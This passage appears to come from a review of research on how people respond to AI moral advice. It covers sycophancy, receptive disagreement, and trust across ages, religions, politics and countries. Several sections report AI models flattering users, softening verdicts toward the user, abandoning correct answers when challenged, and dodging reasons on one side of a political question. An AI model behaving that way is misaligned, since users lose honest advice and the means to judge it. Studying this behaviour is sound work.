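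All four versions scored 53 or 54% on a general knowledge test without any pressure, so the gap in the first column comes from giving in to pressure rather than from knowing less.

Participants liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, they rated its respect for their views at 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the default, and trust averaged 3.73 and 4.26. The objective version scored reliably lower than all three others on respect and satisfaction, and lower than the default on trust. Participants didn't know they were favoring less accurate assistants, because accuracy was measured in a different task and they never saw the results.

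The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, but they did in the direction of the change. On a five-point scale, the objective version moved people 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposals than the default version did.

The odds that a discussion would lower someone's confidence were about five times as high with the objective version as with the default. This result is less certain than the ratings, because the overall difference between the four versions just missed statistical significance after a correction for testing several outcomes. Criticism can't be the only reason people lost confidence, because the strongly sycophantic version had instructions never to say that the user was wrong, yet it had the second-highest share of discussions that lowered confidence. Since the proposals have no correct answers, nobody can say whether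 people were right to become less sure.

The number of exchanges was also similar, but the design left little room for a difference. Naveed and Fain asked for at least four exchanges on each topic and allowed at most seven, although an interface fault let some people stop early. Their software also rejected messages that stated agreement or disagreement without a reason, whereas Ruth could type "I disagree" and leave.

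In a second study, 198 people drafted emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with seven for the mildly sycophantic version. An AI grader rated their finished emails no better, but the less flattering feedback evidently didn't make people stop working.

People can reconsider their views even when they have little trust in the assistant. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, the chatbot that disagreed with everything was the least trusted, yet 59% of its users changed their stated position or became unsure of it, compared with 31% for the balanced chatbot and 33% for the one that always agreed. Only the difference from the balanced chatbot was statistically significant. Users often described the opposing chatbot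 as good at reasoning. Afterwards, everyone discussed the same topic with a person who also disagreed with them. Those who had practised with the opposing chatbot expressed agreement in 31% of their replies to that person, compared with 49% for those who had practised with the agreeing chatbot.

### Disagreement that shows signs of listening

The objective version's low ratings may have been due as much to its manner as to its disagreement. It was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and be brief, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of manner and disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots identical instructions on tone, and most people still chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Disagreement itself therefore seems to put people off, but the way an assistant disagrees can reduce this effect.

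Psychologists use the term conversational receptiveness for language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. A receptive speaker acknowledges the other person's point, mentions areas of agreement and hedges claims, but can still disagree. An assistant might tell Ruth, "I can see how much you care about his children, and I agree that they shouldn't suffer for this. I still think you should report him."

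Receptive writing works well between humans. *Conversational receptiveness* (Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, 2020) found that people who followed a short recipe for it seemed more persuasive and more desirable as future partners. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively also received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. Receptiveness may spread during an argument, since *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* found that one person's receptiveness predicted the other's.

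In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) tested the same idea with chatbots in two experiments on 1,035 Americans. Each participant wrote a few sentences about the political issue on which they held their most extreme view, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. GPT-4o-mini then argued against that view, either bluntly or while acknowledging the participant's views and asking questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

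Both styles of argument made people's views less extreme than the chat about firefighters did, and by almost the same amount (d = 0.28 for the blunt chatbot and 0.27 for the one that listened). But people who had talked to the listening chatbot were more willing to talk to the AI again and to people who held the opposite opinion. They also showed more intellectual humility, or readiness to admit that they might be wrong. Since everyone had to send at least six messages, willingness to talk again is better evidence than conversation length of whether people would keep arguing.

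Part of the benefit may come from avoiding the damage bluntness does. In the first experiment, some people used a chatbot that was receptive but asked no listening questions. They felt no warmer towards their political opponents than the firefighter group did, but considerably warmer than people who had used the blunt chatbot (d = 0.55).

#### Receptive replies to moral questions

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied moral advice in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. They took replies in which a commenter or an AI model had told a Reddit poster that they were in the wrong, and had a model rewrite each reply to be more receptive without changing the verdict. Then 200 people compared the two versions.

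Rewriting the human comments to be more receptive raised their average quality rating by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale. Participants would also rather have taken their own problems to the receptive commenter, and thought the poster would be more likely to listen. The preference was just as clear among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong, so it didn't depend on sympathy for the poster. Rewriting the AI replies added only 0.13 points, probably because they were already fairly receptive. But these were onlookers' opinions, and nobody tested whether people who are told they have behaved badly listen more to a receptive reply.

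There is also a risk that an assistant will soften its verdict along with its tone. To measure this, Isley and colleagues gave models the same conflict twice, once as told by the user and once in a neutral third-person version, and compared how much they blamed the user:

- Deference score = share of cases in which the neutral version drew more blame + half the share in which blame was equal

A score of 0.5 means that, on balance, the user gained nothing by telling the story. Instructions to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models wrote their answer first and then revised only the phrasing, the replies still became much more receptive, but the scores were 0.48 and 0.50. A developer who wants an assistant to disagree kindly with Ruth may therefore need to have it reach a verdict before considering how to phrase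 it.

### Giving way to reasons or to pressure

Arguing with an assistant is useless if it never changes its mind or always does. Suppose an assistant has advised Ruth to report her brother, and she replies that he contacted the benefits office last week and has agreed to repay the money. A good adviser would probably change its verdict, because she has given it a reason to reconsider. It would probably keep its verdict if she only applied pressure by replying, "No, you're wrong, think again."

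Models often back down in the second case too. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges with no content led models to abandon correct factual answers but not to correct wrong ones. So if an assistant backs down when Ruth asks whether it is sure, that is poor evidence that its first answer was wrong.

Users may nonetheless take a change of mind as a good sign. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or a webpage corrected the claim.

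| Who corrected Drew | Trust in Drew (1 to 7) | Drew's perceived expertise (1 to 7) | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections worked about equally well, but people trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself. Several said that admitting a mistake made it seem honest. In the other groups, some people became suspicious of Drew's earlier friendliness, and one thought it had been a cover for lying.

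Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility. Their design supports only the weaker claim that self-correction was better than correction by someone else. They measured trust only at the end and had no group in which Drew made no mistake, so they can't rule out that trust fell even after self-correction. The test statistics imply that Sen and Lee analysed only 102 of the 120 people.

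Drew corrected a factual error, using evidence and without any complaint from the user. Moral verdicts can rarely be corrected this way. If an assistant told Ruth that she had changed its mind, she might give it the same credit for honesty even if it had only given in because she insisted.

### Whether users can tell the difference

Users can notice that an assistant has given way for no good reason only if they can judge reasons. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people are often bad at this when nobody tells them the right answer. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The assistant always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

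When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they came to rely on the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, though the researchers conclude that the two were equally persuasive. Arguing for the truth helped an assistant persuade people only when they were already very confident in their own answer. Of the tactics the assistants used, flattery was most strongly associated with success.

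Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find difficult. In an earlier test with two options per question, students got 47% right, about the same as guessing. Ruth knows much more about her family than most people know about physics, so she may be better at spotting a bad argument about her family. But she won't get feedback, and people in this experiment needed it to learn which assistant to trust.

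*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an assistant responds to the user's reasons at all. In the study, 616 people in the UK either spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, or recorded their views alone. The researchers told some versions of the model to maintain one of these positions, but did not tell them to persuade anyone. An AI judge, checked against human coders, classified the conversations.

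When the model's position was that feminism had not gone far enough, it engaged with the reasons of 83% of users who disagreed, compared with 24.5% when its position was that feminism had gone too far. In the latter case, it more often hedged or changed the subject, but users' ratings of its persuasiveness did not differ significantly between the two positions. Users rated the model as more persuasive when it was sycophantic, although sycophancy was not associated with how far their opinions moved.

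The dodging may still have made the model less persuasive. It moved opinions by 0.96 points on an 11-point scale when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, but by only 0.38 points when it argued the opposite. Weak arguments may have persuaded users less even if they didn't notice the weakness, but there may also be fewer good arguments for the second position. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it tested only one retired model on one topic.

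None of these experiments compared an assistant that concedes to a good argument with one that concedes to insistence. The results make it doubtful that most users could tell the two apart from a single conversation. Ruth could check by repeating her objection without adding anything. If the assistant then changed its verdict, she would know that its agreement was worth little. If it didn't, the verdict could still be wrong, because the assistant might just be stubborn.

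### Assistants that ask questions and give no verdict

A Socratic moral adviser would avoid the problem of yielding by not giving a verdict. Liew and colleagues describe proposals for assistants that question the user's assumptions and encourage independent moral reasoning instead of acting as an authority. Such an assistant might ask Ruth what she would want a stranger to do in her place, or what her brother would have to do for her to feel the matter was settled. But Liew and colleagues' survey was about how people perceive chatbots and did not test this kind of adviser.

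*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which an AI led people through three stages of conversation, each about four minutes long, to help them recognise the limits of their knowledge, consider opposing views and become more willing to revise their beliefs when the evidence is strong. The AI was instructed to be friendly and accepting because people show more humility when they feel understood. Greater humility might help Ruth reason better, but she would still have to decide what to do about her brother.

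Asking questions may also add little when a chatbot is already receptive. In Hruschka and Appel's first experiment, adding listening questions to a receptive chatbot made no detectable difference to its effects. But both versions also argued against the user, so the comparison doesn't show what questions would do alone.

An assistant can also steer people with questions. Frantzi and colleagues counted leading questions, which assume the point at issue, and found that GPT-4o asked them more often when defending the position on which it also dodged users' reasons more often. Asking Ruth "How would you explain to his children why you reported their father?" would push her towards silence without stating a verdict that she could dispute. If she asked what the assistant thought and got only another question, she might suspect it of hiding an opinion, as Silver and Shaw's participants suspected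 people who wouldn't take sides. An assistant could ask questions first and then give its own view if she wanted it, but none of these experiments tested that approach.

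## Differences between individuals and cultures

Researchers have looked for traits that predict whether people give way when an AI assistant disagrees with them. Much of this research measures trust in AI generally, which isn't the same as trust in its moral verdicts. Someone might rely on a chatbot for recipes and tax questions but not want its opinion on her brother, and someone who dislikes AI might still be persuaded by one good argument from it.

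### Age and experience with AI

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when ChatGPT contradicts a moral judgment someone has just made. The 130 participants in Japan were 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. They judged the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem on a scale from 1 (definitely inappropriate to sacrifice one person) to 6 (definitely appropriate). The experimenter then reminded them of their answer and showed them a video of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite answer. They read the argument aloud and judged the case again.

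Over 30% crossed from one side of the scale to the other:

| Dilemma | Aged 19 to 28 | Aged 65 to 83 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% | 32% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% | 37% |

The older group's odds of reversing were about twice the younger group's on the switch problem and one and a half times on the footbridge problem, but the difference across both dilemmas was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The study was too small to reliably detect a difference unless one group's odds were about three and a half times the other's. On the switch problem, though, older people's ratings moved significantly further than younger people's.

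The older participants had been more confident than the students in their first judgments, so a lack of confidence can't explain why they changed their judgments more. Tamura and colleagues suggest that some older participants let ChatGPT do part of the thinking. Older people who reversed their judgment on the footbridge problem had lower scores on nine of the ten parts of an intelligence test than those who didn't. There was no such pattern on the switch problem or among the students. Novelty may also explain the difference, because only 12% of the older group had ever used a chatbot of this kind, compared with 84% of the students.

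The 30% probably overstates ChatGPT's influence. No group judged the dilemmas twice without reading a counterargument, and anyone who began at 3 or 4 had to move only one point to be counted as reversing their judgment. Some people may also have felt that the experimenter expected them to reconsider. The study also didn't include counterarguments from a person, which might have worked just as well. But the researchers note that a live conversation might persuade people more than a video.

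Nobody seems to have repeated the age result. Gallegos and colleagues found that AI labels made messages less persuasive to older Americans. The two results are compatible, because older people could be easier to persuade in general and still discount an argument they know a machine wrote.

Enock and Margetts's survey found that experience with AI was associated with greater trust in it, but experience doesn't clearly change how much AI influences people. In Tamura and colleagues' study, having used a chatbot did not predict who reversed. This is weak evidence, since nearly all the experienced users were young, but it fits Landes and colleagues' finding that a bad experience with an assistant did little to reduce its influence.

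### General attitude to AI

Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 804 native English speakers. Participants read stories in which an organization uses a reliable AI system to look for odd patterns in its employees' decisions. In one story, the AI finds that a loan manager has rejected unusually many mortgage applications from same-sex couples, and in another that a judge has ruled unusually often against companies accused of pollution. Participants said whether they trusted the AI's judgment, whether they thought it was fair, and whether they would act on it by investigating the employee or, in the third experiment, suspending them.

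Participants also answered 20 questions about AI in general, such as whether it is dangerous. In the third experiment, people whose view of AI's benefits was one standard deviation more positive trusted the verdict about a quarter of a standard deviation more. This link was smaller in the first experiment, and there was no clear link in the second. People's general attitude toward AI did not clearly predict whether they would act on the verdict in any of the three experiments.

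Two Japanese studies of influence are consistent with this. Neither Ikeda, whose main study had 1,814 participants, nor Tamura and colleagues found that trust in AI predicted who changed their moral judgment. So if Ruth says she likes AI, she will probably rate its verdict higher, but her attitude is a poor predictor of whether she will report her brother.

People may also turn to AI because they distrust other people. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia whom they would consult in 30 situations, such as wanting revenge on someone or needing to know the year the light bulb was invented. They could choose a chatbot, a voice assistant, someone their own age, an adult or a priest. Overall, the students chose an adult 35% of the time and a chatbot 28%. They mostly chose the chatbot for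 factual questions and people for social and moral ones.

Students who had less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose the chatbot. The researchers call this "deferred trust", meaning that distrust of people leads people to rely on AI instead. But the students had to choose an adviser, so a student who trusted neither priests nor adults might have chosen the chatbot without trusting it much. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model for each adviser in each situation, and with only 55 people such models can easily pick up chance patterns. Earlier Japanese research cited by Ikeda offers some independent support, since it found that people who trusted AI more tended to be more suspicious of human selfishness.

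### Shared politics

Research on human experts gives a reason to expect political differences. *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026) describes three US studies. In the first, 208 people rated how relevant 18 attributes were to whether someone is an expert, and they rated the person's politics as not very relevant. In the second, 498 people read short biographies that omitted the experts' opinions. A relevant degree and long research experience each raised trust by about half a standard deviation, while a degree from a famous university raised it by only about a tenth of one.

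The third study, with 1,776 people, was about abortion. Participants read about the author of a best-selling book on the subject. The author had either a medical degree and a long research career, or a mechanical engineering degree and had started researching abortion only three years before the book came out. Some participants learned that the author shared their view, some learned that the author opposed it, and the rest learned nothing about the author's view.

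| Author | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Less qualified, shared the participant's view | 5.05 |
| Highly qualified, view unknown | 4.92 |
| Highly qualified, opposed the participant's view | 4.01 |
| Less qualified, view unknown | 3.98 |

In a study by Güngör and colleagues, participants trusted an author who agreed with them about abortion more than one who didn't, even when the first was an engineer and the second a doctor. The author's view accounted for about 20% of the variation in trust, and credentials for about 8%. Participants even thought that an author's academic background was more relevant when the author agreed with them. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights were about equally biased, and people with stronger moral convictions were more biased. Güngör and colleagues note that credentials might matter more on subjects that people haven't been fighting over for decades.

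Liu and Moore's experiments show that agreement also matters when a verdict comes from an AI. In the third experiment, people who supported LGBTQ+ rights more strongly were more willing to suspend an employee when the AI's finding suited liberals (β = 0.21, meaning that one standard deviation more support went with 0.21 standard deviations more willingness). Support made almost no difference when the finding suited conservatives (β = −0.01). The first two experiments used people's overall politics and also found an effect of agreement, though in the first it was clear only for willingness to act.

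Liu and Moore expected conservatives to be more biased than liberals, but found the opposite. However, only 14% of participants in the third experiment placed themselves right of centre, so the experiments provide little evidence about conservatives.

We don't yet know whether shared politics outweighs competence when the expert is an AI. Liu and Moore told all participants that the AI was reliable, so they couldn't compare the effect of its politics with the effect of its record. In the third experiment, trust in the verdict was more strongly linked to a person's general attitude to AI than to their support for LGBTQ+ rights. The AI's task was to detect statistical patterns, which leaves less room for opinion than moral advice does.

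Whether people agree with an AI's moral verdict probably has a large effect on how credible they find it, as agreement did in studies by Stray and colleagues and by Myers and Everett. A direct test would repeat the abortion study with two chatbots, one with an excellent record on medical questions and one with a poor record, and vary which side each took. Most people know what a medical degree is, but few could say what makes one chatbot better qualified than another, so an AI's credentials might affect its credibility even less than a person's do.

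### Religion

Religious authorities have been wary of AI. The Vatican has cautioned against putting human creations in God's place, and an AI "priest" on Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of launch. Believers might therefore avoid asking a chatbot about right and wrong.

Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found the opposite. They ran two preregistered surveys, one of 348 US adults in March 2025 and one of another 347 that September. The main question was how often people sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, from never to at least once a day. In both surveys, people who considered themselves more religious sought this advice more often, as did people who prayed and attended services more.

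Religious people seem to ask chatbots for more moral advice mainly because they seek more moral advice of every kind. The researchers also asked how often participants consulted 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI, and this general habit accounted for most of the link between religiosity and consulting chatbots. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities explained a smaller part. The researchers had considered several other explanations, including that people who believe in objective moral truths might care less about who conveys them. For many believers, a chatbot may be another source of advice alongside the pastor and the family, and they don't necessarily accept what it says.

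These were all self-reports on similar scales, and some people choose high numbers whatever the question. They would report more prayer, more advice from friends and more advice from chatbots, which would produce some of the same correlations. The results also apply mainly to Christians, who made up 57 to 58% of the samples. Among people who followed only one religion, neither survey had more than five Muslims, five Hindus or three Buddhists.

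*How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* surveyed students in Poland and the UK and also found that the more religious ones expressed more trust in AI. This result is about general trust, but it makes the American pattern less likely to be a fluke. Zheng and colleagues also cite research from 2023 in which exposure to robot preachers weakened people's religious commitment. A believer might consult a machine in private and still think less of a church that used one to preach.

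### Uncertainty and moral expertise

The personality trait with the best evidence is the tendency to find decisions hard, which in Ikeda's study was associated with following advice from both ChatGPT and human experts. Using a different method, Tamura and colleagues similarly found that people were more likely to reverse their judgment on a dilemma if they had found it difficult. On the switch problem, people who were less confident in their first answer were also more likely to reverse it.

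These are partly different things, since Ikeda measured a lasting trait and Tamura and colleagues measured a feeling about one case. Both results came from Japan, and neither seems specific to AI. Research has long found that people also use human advice more when a task is hard and they are unsure. Ruth's uncertainty about her brother may therefore matter more than her personality or her opinion of chatbots.

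It is less clear whether people who know more about ethics are harder to impress. Meincke and colleagues' panel of scholars and clergy was too small to settle the question. Experts might also be better than other people at resisting a bad argument, but asking which of two good replies they prefer doesn't test this.

### The same advice in several countries

Most of the main results about credibility come from English-speaking countries. Aharoni and colleagues compared AI with humans using US raters, as did Dillion and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy included only English speakers in the US, and the research on balanced political answers, perceived slant and partisan warnings was also American. The evidence that neutral people seem less honest comes from North America. Myers and Everett's research on utilitarian advisers and Landes and colleagues' research on selfish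 advice come from Britain. Any of these results might hold elsewhere, but that needs to be tested.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports the largest experiment on the subject so far, with 6,896 people in 12 countries. As in Britain, people generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, and the gap was wider for utilitarian advice than for rule-based advice. People still moved their own judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was rule-based. Earlier experiments had also found that AI advice can influence people who trust it less than human advice, but mostly in single countries.

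The result for utilitarian advice is a little surprising, because in Myers and Everett's second study, giving utilitarian advice reduced trust in human advisers more than in AI advisers. Differences in the dilemmas or the countries might explain the discrepancy. An average over 12 countries can also hide a country where people trust AI advisers as much as human ones, so the overall result is a poor guide to any particular country.

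In smaller studies, a difference in method can easily look like a difference in culture. Ikeda suggested that Japanese people might be harder to persuade about pushing a man off a bridge than Krügel and colleagues' American participants were. But 37% of Tamura and colleagues' Japanese participants reversed their judgment on almost the same problem. Tamura's participants read a long argument against their own answer aloud in front of an experimenter, whereas Ikeda's read a short comment online. That difference explains the results at least as well as nationality does.

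#### AI authority in India

India is the best-studied case of a country where AI has a good reputation. Kapania and colleagues reported in 2022 that 79.2% of their 459 survey respondents in India accepted AI decisions. They also interviewed 32 people, and concluded that AI had a kind of authority there, meaning that it could influence what people did without adequate evidence of what it could do. They saw this in four attitudes: people had faith in AI, forgave its mistakes, blamed themselves when it went wrong and felt grateful for it.

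*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) suggests one source of AI's authority in India. Its interviewees described strong hopes that AI would help the country develop, and a view of AI as neutral and free of human involvement. It also cites a 2019 international survey in which Indians were the most likely to call AI exciting and mostly good for society.

Both studies are about AI systems in general. If the same attitudes extended to moral advice, a user whose chatbot gave her bad advice about her family might conclude that she had explained the problem badly. But someone who accepts a computer's decision on a loan may not accept its moral judgment of a family member.

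People can also accept AI without preferring it to human advisers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an experiment on human and AI expert advisers in India and in countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Indian participants trusted the human advisers' abilities more, while OECD participants trusted the AI's more. Both groups relied on the two kinds of adviser to a similar degree. Indian participants were also much more willing than OECD participants to hold the AI, its programmer and its producer responsible. People in India seem able to think highly of AI and more highly still of human experts, which a survey about AI alone would not show.

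### Surveys about personal and moral roles

International surveys rarely ask about moral verdicts, but some ask about roles in which a machine would have to give personal advice. Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries about handing socially important roles to AI. mHealthSpot's *Millions willing to trust AI with therapy* reports the share of people who would use AI in four such roles, worldwide and in the UK:

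| Role | Worldwide | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or companion | 75% | Over 50% |
| Mental health counsellor | 61% | 41% |
| Teacher of children | 50% | 25% |
| Doctor | 45% | 25% |

Trust was highest in countries where healthcare is expensive or hard to get. The differences in the table may therefore partly reflect access to care. Someone who can't afford a therapist may accept an AI one without thinking it any good, while a British person with the same opinion of AI could refuse it because a better option is available.

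How people rate AI also depends on what it is compared with. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, nearly 38% of 1,052 people in 68 countries thought that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. This may reflect distrust of politicians more than trust in chatbots. The sample is also too small to compare countries, with an average of about 15 people in each.

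*Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) found that participants in both China and the United States trusted AI less than people close to them but more than distant ones. This study also measured general trust rather than trust in moral advice. If the same pattern held for moral advice, Ruth would trust a chatbot less than her best friend but more than a stranger on a forum in either country.

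### How countries can seem to differ when they don't

A gap between two countries' average scores can have several causes besides a difference in trust, the simplest being translation. In some languages the nearest word for "trust" refers to relying on a tool, while in others it refers to believing in a person. Researchers usually have a second translator translate the questions back into the original language, which catches plain errors but can miss such differences in meaning. The advice also has to be translated, and a reply that sounds tactful in English may sound evasive or cold in Japanese.

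People also use rating scales differently across countries. In some they tend to agree with whatever the statement says, and in others they avoid the ends of the scale. In 2002, Heine and colleagues described a further problem, the reference-group effect, in which people judge themselves against those around them. An Indian woman who trusts AI less than her friends do and a German man who trusts it more than his friends do might both rate their trust as 4 out of 7, even if she trusts it far more than he does.

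A habit of choosing high numbers should raise ratings of both humans and AI, so one remedy is to compare the two within each country before comparing countries. The experiments with AI and human advisers do this, but most opinion surveys don't. Another remedy is to record what people do, which avoids rating scales. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* used economic games in which 397 people in Japan played with either a human or an AI partner. About two-thirds cooperated when the partner was human. However, the comparison group was 403 Americans from an earlier dataset, so the two groups also played at different times.

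Changes in which countries are surveyed can also distort trends over time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the countries in Ipsos's annual survey of attitudes to AI have changed since 2022. Adding a few countries where people are enthusiastic about AI raises the world average even if nobody has changed their mind.

Another problem is that people in different countries may have different assistants in mind when asked about "AI". A respondent in China probably thinks of a Chinese model, and an American of ChatGPT. Even a single model can give different moral advice in different languages, and models trained mostly on English text tend to reflect Western views. An experiment can avoid this by showing everyone the same reply, provided the translations keep its meaning, but it then measures reactions to a text that local users might never receive.

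The same verdict can be popular in one country and unpopular in another. Suppose an assistant says that Ruth should report her brother, and it says this to people in two countries, one where most people put the law first and one where most put family first. People in the first country will tend to agree with the assistant more, and so trust it more. Average trust would then differ even if people in both countries felt the same about machines. To separate the effect of agreement from that of attitudes toward machines, researchers could ask people for their own verdict first, give half of them advice that agrees with it and half advice that doesn't, and tell some people in each half that the advice came from a human and the rest that it came from an AI.
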